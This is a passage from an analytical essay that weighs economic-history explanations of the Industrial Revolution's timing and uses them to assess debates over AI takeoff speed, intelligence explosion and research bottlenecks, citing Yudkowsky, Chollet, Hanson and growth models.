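The smaller population can stay below the threshold for thousands of years while it slowly grows. Once it crosses the threshold, growth takes off within a few generations, without a change in climate, a mutation or a lucky invention to start it. In Galor and Weil's full model, each extra year of schooling eventually adds less, so growth settles at a high, steady rate. Smaller families also stop population growth from using up the gains, so income per person keeps rising.

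England's history does not follow this order very closely. English women had more children around 1815 than in the mid-eighteenth century, and family size began its lasting fall only in the 1870s. Elementary schooling became compulsory in 1880. Kelly and colleagues cite evidence that average schooling hardly rose during the Industrial Revolution and that Britain did not lead Europe in literacy. Many historians also think the first factories reduced the demand for skill, according to another VoxEU article. However, a study of nineteenth-century France found that new technology encouraged people to get more education.

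Galor and Weil can explain the rise in births because their model includes a middle period in which incomes and population grow together before parents turn to schooling. Schooling helps to explain why growth continued after about 1870, but not why people began to build spinning machines a century earlier. Apprenticeship, a form of education that average years of schooling leave out, could partly explain that earlier start, but it did not lead to smaller families in this period.

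France also fits the model poorly, because French parents began to have fewer children in the late eighteenth century, before most of them had much schooling or lived near a factory. The evidence from Prussia fits better. In 2010 Sascha Becker, Francesco Cinnirella and Ludger Woessmann found that Prussian counties with more schooling in 1849 had fewer children, and their tests suggested that schooling and family size affected each other. Parents did sometimes choose between more children and better-educated ones, but they did not always switch to fewer, better-educated children when the model implies they should.

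### Clark's survival of the richest

Gregory Clark thinks the people themselves changed. In *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), he used English wills, mostly from around 1600, to show that the richest men left about twice as many surviving children as the poorest. There were too few high positions for all these children, so many became small farmers, craftsmen or labourers. Clark argues that they took their parents' habits with them, including patience, hard work and an interest in reading, and that over centuries these habits spread through the whole population. He thinks the children learned some of these traits and may have inherited others genetically.

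He cites the fall in interest rates, from about 10 per cent in medieval England to 4 or 5 per cent by the eighteenth century, as evidence that people had become more patient. But interest rates also fall when loans become safer, and literacy can spread because books get cheaper.

The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey objected that the advantages of rich families fade too quickly. If children keep half of whatever sets their parents apart from the average, about 6 per cent is left after four generations. Clark later used rare surnames to argue that families keep about three-quarters of their underlying advantage in each generation, which would leave 32 per cent after four. Other researchers dispute his method.

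A further problem is the small number of people involved. In 2011 Nina Boberg-Fazlic, Paul Sharp and Jacob Weisdorf confirmed from parish records that wealthier English families had more children until about 1700. They also found that these children moved down into other classes, but were few compared with the children of the poor.

There is also no direct evidence of genetic change. Most of the rise that Akbari and colleagues found in genetic scores linked to schooling came more than 2,000 years ago, and nobody has shown that the relevant genes changed faster in England than in France or China. Allen calculated that the jenny would have lost French spinners money, which offers a simpler explanation for why they ignored it. Clark has good evidence about family size, but much weaker evidence that it produced the Industrial Revolution.

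### Whether industry had to begin when it did

In Galor and Weil's model, a take-off is unavoidable as long as the population keeps growing, but they built the model to produce one, so it is not independent evidence that history had to turn out this way. The model also gives no firm date. In the example above, a population that stops growing at 4.9 per cent never takes off. Charles Jones's point that ideas get harder to find is one reason why progress might stall. Wrigley's limit on energy is another, since without coal near the surface, people might have reached eighteenth-century Holland's level of development and gone no further.

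The economic historian Nicholas Crafts suggested in 1977 that Britain's lead over France may have been luck. If Britain had a 60 per cent chance of industrialising first and France 40 per cent, nobody could work out those odds from a single result. Levine adds that industry spread much faster than farming had, so other countries borrowed British machines before they could invent their own. We therefore cannot tell whether France would have industrialised on its own twenty years later, or China two hundred years later, or neither.

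By 1700, an industrial take-off somewhere in north-western Europe within a century or two looks likely. Coal already supplied half of England's energy, scholars understood air pressure, and England had mechanics who could build precise machines. These conditions had developed over centuries and did not depend on Hargreaves or on spinners' wages in the 1760s. Kelly and colleagues likewise describe British industrialisation as a long process that depended on historical circumstances.

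The case that industry was inevitable is much weaker for earlier centuries. Song China might have begun lasting industrial growth around 1100, some 650 years before Europe did, if it had had a similar exchange between theory and craft. Europe might have lost that exchange to war or to a ruler who controlled the whole continent. Several centuries either way is small compared with the 11,250 years between farming and industry, so industry could have been likely to appear eventually, even if it wasn't bound to start in the 1760s.

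## What the delay implies for artificial intelligence

People had brains about as large as ours for roughly 290,000 years before they had farms, and for another 11,250 years before they had factories. Some writers on artificial intelligence conclude from this that a very intelligent machine would also need a long time to change the world, because intelligence achieves little without knowledge, tools and institutions. Others think machines could change it quickly, because they would start with these things, which early people lacked. The disagreement matters most for the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better AI systems and each improvement makes the next one come sooner.

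### Hunter-gatherers and the single brain

Bostrom argues that human achievements owe much to the design of the individual brain, and not only to membership of a giant collective intelligence. His evidence includes isolated bands of hunter-gatherers, who have skills that no other animal has even though they belong to no large society.

Katja Grace replied in the discussion of *Superintelligence 5* that an isolated band still benefits from the knowledge of a much larger group, because earlier generations passed it down through language, a difficulty Bostrom admits in a footnote. Grace argued that if people were special only in how well they accumulate knowledge from one another, a small band would not clearly be any less capable than it is. She wondered whether chimpanzees' results on intellectual tasks might be better evidence.

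The stone tools that Paige and Perreault studied favour Grace's view, because people who had never worked stone made only simple tools, much like those of other primates. Without teaching, a modern brain seems to give little advantage at this task, although beginners have also had little practice. Hunter-gatherers, who have both human brains and inherited knowledge, achieve far more than chimpanzees can, but this comparison does not show how much brains and knowledge each contribute.

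### What evolution gained from better brains

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about superhuman AI, uses a much earlier part of human history. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, argues roughly as follows:

1. Evolution improves brains blindly, by keeping lucky mutations and combinations of genes.
2. Even so, in about five million years it turned the brain of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of ours, into the human brain, and there is no sign that each improvement took longer than the last.
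3. Engineers who understand what they are improving should do better than evolution, and a machine that improves its own design also becomes a better engineer.
4. The gains from improving machine minds are therefore probably large, and each gain could speed up the next.

Yudkowsky supports the second premise with an argument about energy. The brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy. If a mutation let it do the same thinking with less, and extra thinking were of little use, natural selection would favour a smaller brain and the body would use the saved energy elsewhere. But human brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so better design must have made extra brain tissue more useful. Economists know a similar effect from lighting, where more efficient lamps can lead people to spend more on light.

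This evidence is about the period before the delay. Brains had reached today's size by 300,000 years ago, and Yudkowsky accepts that very recent evolution has not strongly selected for larger ones. Natural selection also rewards surviving children, not inventions. Yudkowsky's example of extreme human ability, the mathematician John von Neumann, had only one child. The growth of the brain is therefore good evidence that small changes in design can greatly improve thinking, but weaker evidence about how soon better thinking produces new technology.

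Yudkowsky also considers whether our ancestors may have gained most from learning to pass on knowledge. A species can make that change only once, so improving a mind beyond the human level might bring no comparable gain. He replies that humans may have barely begun to share knowledge, since people teach each other slowly and imperfectly, while machines could copy whole skills from one to another. But he grants that the first 1 per cent of sharing might be worth more than the remaining 99 per cent.

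As evidence that better ways of sharing information still help, he cites the printing press, which came long after speech and writing and seemed to bring larger gains than either. This evidence is only moderately strong, because industry came centuries after the press and also needed skilled mechanics.

### Hanson's record of past growth

In a debate with Yudkowsky in 2008, Robin Hanson credited human success mostly to the sharing of innovations. He preferred to forecast from the long record of growth, because people who reason from the details of a new technology tend to be overconfident. By his count, growth had jumped to a faster rate about four times, with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. He expected another jump within about a century, after which the economy would take between a week and a month to double.

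Hanson forecast disruptive change, but he expected growth to come from the whole economy rather than from a single self-improving machine. He imagined software copies of human brains that people could produce as fast as they could build computers.

Yudkowsky objected that forecasters who rely on past trends disagree about which trend to use. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for example, extrapolated from the steady improvement of computer chips. Yudkowsky also argued that any trend produced by human researchers may change when the researchers do. If human engineers double computer speed every 18 months, engineers whose minds run on those computers should need 18 months for the first doubling, nine for the second and four and a half for the third, so the speed would become infinite after 36 months.

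Yudkowsky did not expect that to happen literally, because progress would run into physical limits. He argued that past growth rates depended on human brains that ran at a constant speed. That is a fair criticism of Hanson's exact numbers, but Yudkowsky concedes that his own account supports only vague predictions. Hanson's record at least shows that growth can speed up enormously while brains stay almost the same.

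### Chollet on civilisation and the brain

The AI researcher François Chollet puts even more weight on culture. In a 2017 essay, he argued that an intelligence explosion is impossible because "our brains are modules in a cognitive system much larger than ourselves" and can do little outside the society that trained them. A gifted child born 10,000 years ago, he wrote, would have learned a language of perhaps 5,000 words, read nothing and met few intellectual challenges.

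Chollet therefore thinks that a machine with a superhuman brain would achieve little more than a clever person. Only civilisation as a whole can build better AI, and civilisation improves slowly because each part that speeds up is soon held back by another.

*The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) makes a related distinction between intelligence, which belongs to an individual, and "techne", the ability to solve problems with the help of tools. It uses this distinction to examine the argument that AI could threaten human existence. The distinction also describes the delay well, since individual intelligence changed little while techne grew enormously.

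Yudkowsky's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017) answers Chollet point by point. Chollet had mentioned children who grow up in the wild and never learn to speak. Yudkowsky replied that the brain could safely evolve to rely on other people, because children have always had them, just as the visual part of the brain relies on light. Such children show that the brain needs company to develop, but not that company accounts for most of what it can do.

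Chollet also argued that the cleverest people do not take over the world. Yudkowsky replied that all human brains have nearly the same design, so the differences between people are little evidence of what a different design could do. By the same reasoning, someone who had studied only chimpanzees could have concluded that nobody would ever walk on the Moon.

Yudkowsky's best example is the board game Go. People built up their knowledge of the game over many generations, and no beginner could rediscover it alone. In 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero reached a level far above any human in three days by playing against itself, without studying human games. Many minds also do not automatically combine into one better mind. In a chess match Yudkowsky describes, Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who had coordinated online with the help of four chess masters.

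AlphaGo Zero shows that a machine can sometimes do without inherited knowledge. But the winner of a Go game is clear as soon as it ends, and a program can play millions of games. An Ice Age forager who planted barley would have waited months for one result, which the weather might have made misleading. AlphaGo Zero therefore weakens Chollet's claim that culture is indispensable, but it doesn't show how quickly a machine could learn about things that take time to test.

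Chollet's claim that civilisation improves in a straight line is harder to defend, because the world economy has grown far faster since industry began than it did in the farming era. Yudkowsky accepts that recent scientific progress has been closer to linear, but he blames badly run institutions for that.

### What evolution was selecting for

Paul Christiano thinks that both the speed of human evolution and the contrast with chimpanzees mislead people about AI. Issa Rice's wiki's *Changing selection pressures argument* sets out his reasoning:

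1. For most of the time since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, evolution did not select for scientific ability or for accumulating culture.
2. At some point it began to select for something of this kind, and ability then rose quickly.
3. AI developers try to make their systems useful from the start.
4. AI should therefore improve more continuously, without a similar jump.

The delay fits the first premise in one respect. Evolution cannot have selected people for their skill at running factories or proving theorems, because neither activity existed yet. Those abilities must have been side effects of selection for something else. AI companies, in contrast, test directly for skill in mathematics and programming.

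In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo criticises Christiano's argument. He calls his own points speculative and says they made him only slightly more confident that change would be very fast. Even the continuous change that Christiano expects would be fast by ordinary standards.

People disagree about whether AI developers would notice a simple change that makes a huge difference. In the discussion of *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them better at accumulating culture?*, one participant thought such changes very likely existed, since humans evolved somehow. To this participant, the important question was whether people would overlook similar changes to AI.

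The history of the steam engine suggests that trying to improve a technology does not guarantee steady progress. Engineers worked with Newcomen's design for half a century before Watt thought of a separate condenser, a simple change that greatly reduced the coal the engine burned. AI developers may find such improvements sooner because they run far more experiments than those engineers could.

In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Quintin Pope gives a different reason to expect no jump. An animal learns throughout its life, but almost everything it has learned is lost when it dies. Its genes carry over, but evolution changes them very slowly. Once people could build on what their predecessors had learned, their abilities could grow much faster than their genes changed. Pope argues that developers do not train AI in a way that loses most of what was learned, and that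 AI therefore has no equivalent advance ahead of it.

A good reason not to apply the human timetable directly to AI is that chatbots learn from a huge body of human writing during training, so they already have much of what culture gave people. But they could still gain from building on one another's discoveries. AI systems now produce important new mathematics, which later systems can learn from.

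### Limits that copying removes

Some causes of the delay hardly apply to machines. In Kremer's model, early invention was slow because few people were alive to have ideas. Parents needed many years and enough food to raise and teach each new person. Anyone with enough computers can copy a trained AI model in far less time.

However, more minds do not always bring proportionally more ideas. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 5*, Phil Goetz reported that significant advances per scientist had fallen by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He thought the number of scientists had risen about as much, so the overall rate of progress had hardly changed. He blamed the decline on the difficulty of noticing and spreading good work. A researcher who studied graphene, a one-atom-thick form of carbon, thought scientists had used up the easy discoveries. Early graphene experiments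 were fairly simple, but each new one had to be harder than the last.

Counts of "significant" advances depend heavily on which ones people remember, so Goetz's figures are weak evidence. But either explanation could limit machine researchers too. Copies of one AI system may also make the same mistakes and miss the same opportunities. In Henrich's model, skills improve when someone happens to guess differently and does better, so a million identical copies might discover less than a million varied people.

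A clearer difference between machines and people is how much skill is lost in copying. In Henrich's model, the number of learners needed to keep a skill is e^(α/β − ε), where α is how much a typical learner loses. A perfect copy loses nothing, so α is zero and the threshold falls to about 0.56, which means one surviving copy is enough. A group of machines could lose the skill of making a tool, as Tasmanians may have done, only if someone deleted every copy.

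Machines also start with stored knowledge. Early people had no writing, and even a medieval scholar had access to few books, but developers can train a model on much of what people have ever published. Skills that nobody has written down, like many of those of Britain's early mechanics, are harder for a model to learn, so one trained on every manual may still lack the dexterity of a good instrument maker.

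### Limits outside the mind

Other causes of the delay had little to do with how well people could think. The first is that people may have no reason to use an invention. Foragers who understood how seeds grow often had no reason to farm, and French spinners would have lost money on the jenny. A company deciding whether to buy an AI system has to make a similar calculation, which includes the cost of checking the system's work. Competition can force a company to adopt AI, as it may have forced people to farm, because a company cannot easily ignore rivals that cut their costs.

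Physical experiments also take time. Brain cells fire at most about 200 times a second, and Yudkowsky estimates that machine thought could run at least a million times as fast as ours. At that speed, a year of human thinking would take about 31 seconds, but barley would still take months to ripen. Another participant in the discussion of Bostrom's book pointed out that a superintelligent drug developer would have to follow patients for years to learn a drug's long-term effects.

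Energy limited growth before people used coal. AI companies can draw on modern power stations, but every additional copy of a model needs chips and electricity, much as every additional forager needed food. Yudkowsky expects better software to bring larger gains than more hardware, which would make energy less of a limit. Hanson's forecast depends more on the number of machines, and therefore on how fast people can build and power them.

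Institutions may be the slowest to change. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect the pace of human and organisational change to limit AI's effects more than the pace of technical progress does. Their example is medicine, where AI may speed up the search for drugs but clinical trials take years because of regulations and safety risks. They think the next step is to ask how testing could become faster, perhaps through computer simulation.

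*AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes a longer case for this view and compares AI with electricity and the internet. The history of farming partly supports it, since a better understanding of rice would not have helped the two Batek men who had to share their harvest. But a government or company can deliberately rewrite its rules, which a group of foragers with strong customs and no ruler could seldom do.

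### Why one history supports both conclusions

The delay is good evidence that a human-level brain is not enough for rapid change. A machine with the same brainpower might not be as slow, because it could avoid the obstacles that foragers faced. Foragers in tiny, isolated bands that depended on memory were short of people, teachers and records, whereas an AI system can copy itself, pass on skills exactly and use a library.

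But the history does not show that removing those obstacles would be enough either. Over the past 300,000 years, human brains have changed little while population, knowledge and institutions have changed enormously, so the record shows how much those changes can add to a fixed level of intelligence. It contains no case of intelligence rising far above ours while everything else stayed the same, which is the case Yudkowsky and Chollet disagree about.

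Going back to our split from chimpanzees does not solve the problem, because brains, language and culture all changed together. Stout and Hecht (2017) warn that the usual comparisons between species are poorly suited to explaining unique events such as human cumulative culture. More direct evidence has to come from AI itself.

### Fast proofs and slower experiments

In mathematics, the limits outside the mind matter least. Mathematicians need no laboratory, and a computer can check a proof written in a suitable formal language. In October 2026, AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long computers need to solve certain logic problems. According to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's version came with a machine-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days. In November,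 AI also helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers.

These results are hard to reconcile with Chollet's claim that a better artificial mind would achieve no more than a clever person, but they do not show that such a mind could manage without human culture. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reviewed an OpenAI proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes part of the physics of atomic nuclei. They accepted the proof but wrote that it lacked proper credit for the human work it was based on.

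In experimental science, the effects have been smaller so far. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed more than 600 American and British scientists, who estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. In a 40-hour week, that is like having about a fifth more time. Most put the time back into research. But according to Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, nearly half reported a growing backlog of untested ideas.

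Scientists also reported that they spend a lot of time checking AI output and that they choose safer questions. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as some stages of research become easier, the bottleneck moves to experiments and validation. In an interview with Gamble, Codreanu said that discovery still depends on tasks that AI may not yet do well. The survey measures how much time scientists think they save, not how many more discoveries they make, so it cannot show the size of the overall effect.

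Other evidence supports this. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the clearest breakthroughs have come in fields that already had large, well-organised datasets, such as protein structure, and that testing AI's suggestions remains slow and expensive. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) also describes validation as a new bottleneck, although the company would benefit if scientists used AI more.

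Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's messages. Scientists asked for clarification, checks or changes after about a third of requests. Of those surveyed, 98 per cent expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, but they had all signed up for a ChatGPT plan for researchers, so they were probably more enthusiastic about AI than most scientists.

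An intelligence explosion depends especially on whether AI can do AI research. According to Kapoor and colleagues, AI has improved rapidly on tasks whose answers are easy to check, and the gap between these and open-ended tasks is widening. When they had leading AI agents do open-ended research and write papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. This was a first round, and newer models may do better. But the gap resembles the one between Go and farming, since a system improves most easily where it can quickly find out whether it was right.

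### Growth models with machine researchers

Economists can model AI by counting machines as additional researchers. If AI greatly improves the process of discovery, it becomes what some call an "invention of a method of invention" and could raise growth for a long time. The effect depends on how fast the number of researchers grows and how quickly ideas become harder to find.

Charles Jones's model of human research gives a simple starting point:

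**Long-run growth of technology = growth in the number of researchers ÷ (1 − φ)**

As before, the lower φ is, the faster ideas become harder to find. The table compares a number of researchers that grows by 1 per cent a year, as a human population might, with a hypothetical case in which machines make the total grow by 30 per cent a year.

| φ | Technology growth with 1% more researchers a year | Technology growth with 30% more researchers a year |
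|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 60% |
| 0 | 1% | 30% |
| −2.1 | 0.3% | 9.7% |

The last row uses the estimate from American research by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. Even with that pessimistic estimate, technology would improve about 30 times as fast as with human researchers alone. The calculation assumes that a machine can fully replace a human researcher and that companies can keep adding machines at the same rate.

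Growth might accelerate even without more computers, if AI researchers make their own software more efficient. Suppose companies have a fixed number of computers, C, and let A measure how efficient the software is. When A doubles, the same computers can run twice as many researchers, so the number of researchers is C × A. Putting this into Jones's equation for the growth rate of technology gives:

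**Growth rate of software efficiency = g × C × A^φ**

Here g is how productive each researcher is. If φ is above 0, each improvement speeds up the next; if it is 0, progress stays steady; and if it is below 0, progress slows. In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined studies of several kinds of software and concluded that this feedback could overcome the growing difficulty of finding improvements. With Bloom's φ of −2.1, however, the feedback would fade. Nobody knows which result better describes AI systems that do research on AI.

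In 2023, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed arguments about whether AI could speed up growth of the whole economy about tenfold, as the Industrial Revolution had done. Their main argument resembles Kremer's, with machine workers in place of extra people. They thought such growth was plausible if AI could replace human labour broadly, but too uncertain for anyone to be confident about it.

### Tasks that nobody can speed up

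The strongest objection to these models is that research includes many tasks, and the slow ones limit its pace. In a 2017 model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, growth may depend less on what machines do extremely well than on essential tasks that remain hard to improve. A key number in the model measures how easily one task can replace another. Slow laboratory tests matter less if extra computer simulations can replace them, but they limit how fast research can go if every discovery needs both.

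The simplest version assumes that the tasks follow one another and that the slow ones take as long as before:

**Overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − a + a/S)**

Here a is the share of a project's time that AI can speed up, and S is how many times faster that part becomes. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* gives the example of reading the literature and thinking of hypotheses, which might take 5 per cent of a project. Even if AI makes that part 100 times as fast, the project ends less than 5 per cent sooner.

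| Share of the project that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if that part is 10 times as fast | Overall speed-up if it is 100 times as fast | Limit if it takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

The formula helps identify what optimistic forecasts assume. According to MIT FutureTech's *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years, a tenfold speed-up. If AI made its part of the work 100 times as fast, that part would have to account for about 91 per cent of the time research now takes to achieve a tenfold speed-up overall. It would have to include much of the time people spend on laboratory work and trials.

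In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky similarly guessed that running AI researchers' minds 1,000 times as fast might speed up their progress about 50-fold, even if they could do no new physics or biology experiments. By the same formula, thinking would have to take up about 98 per cent of the time in AI research. That share is more believable for programming than for biology, but AI researchers also have to wait for computers to finish training models.

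The formula is too pessimistic if better thinking reduces the number of slow tasks. A little theory, for example, could reduce the number of methods a smith has to try when working out how to make steel. Similarly, an AI system that accurately predicts which drugs will fail could save years of trials, even if it cannot shorten any single trial.

People can also redesign the slow part. Blekhman describes Capable, a San Francisco company that announced a laboratory able to go from AI-led drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. AI drug design is one of the laboratory's six parts, along with computing infrastructure, rapid chemical synthesis, quality control, cell tests, and mouse tests. The company got faster results by bringing all six together. Eighteenth-century inventors similarly needed better cylinders as well as better ideas. Trials that follow human patients for years would be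 much harder to shorten.
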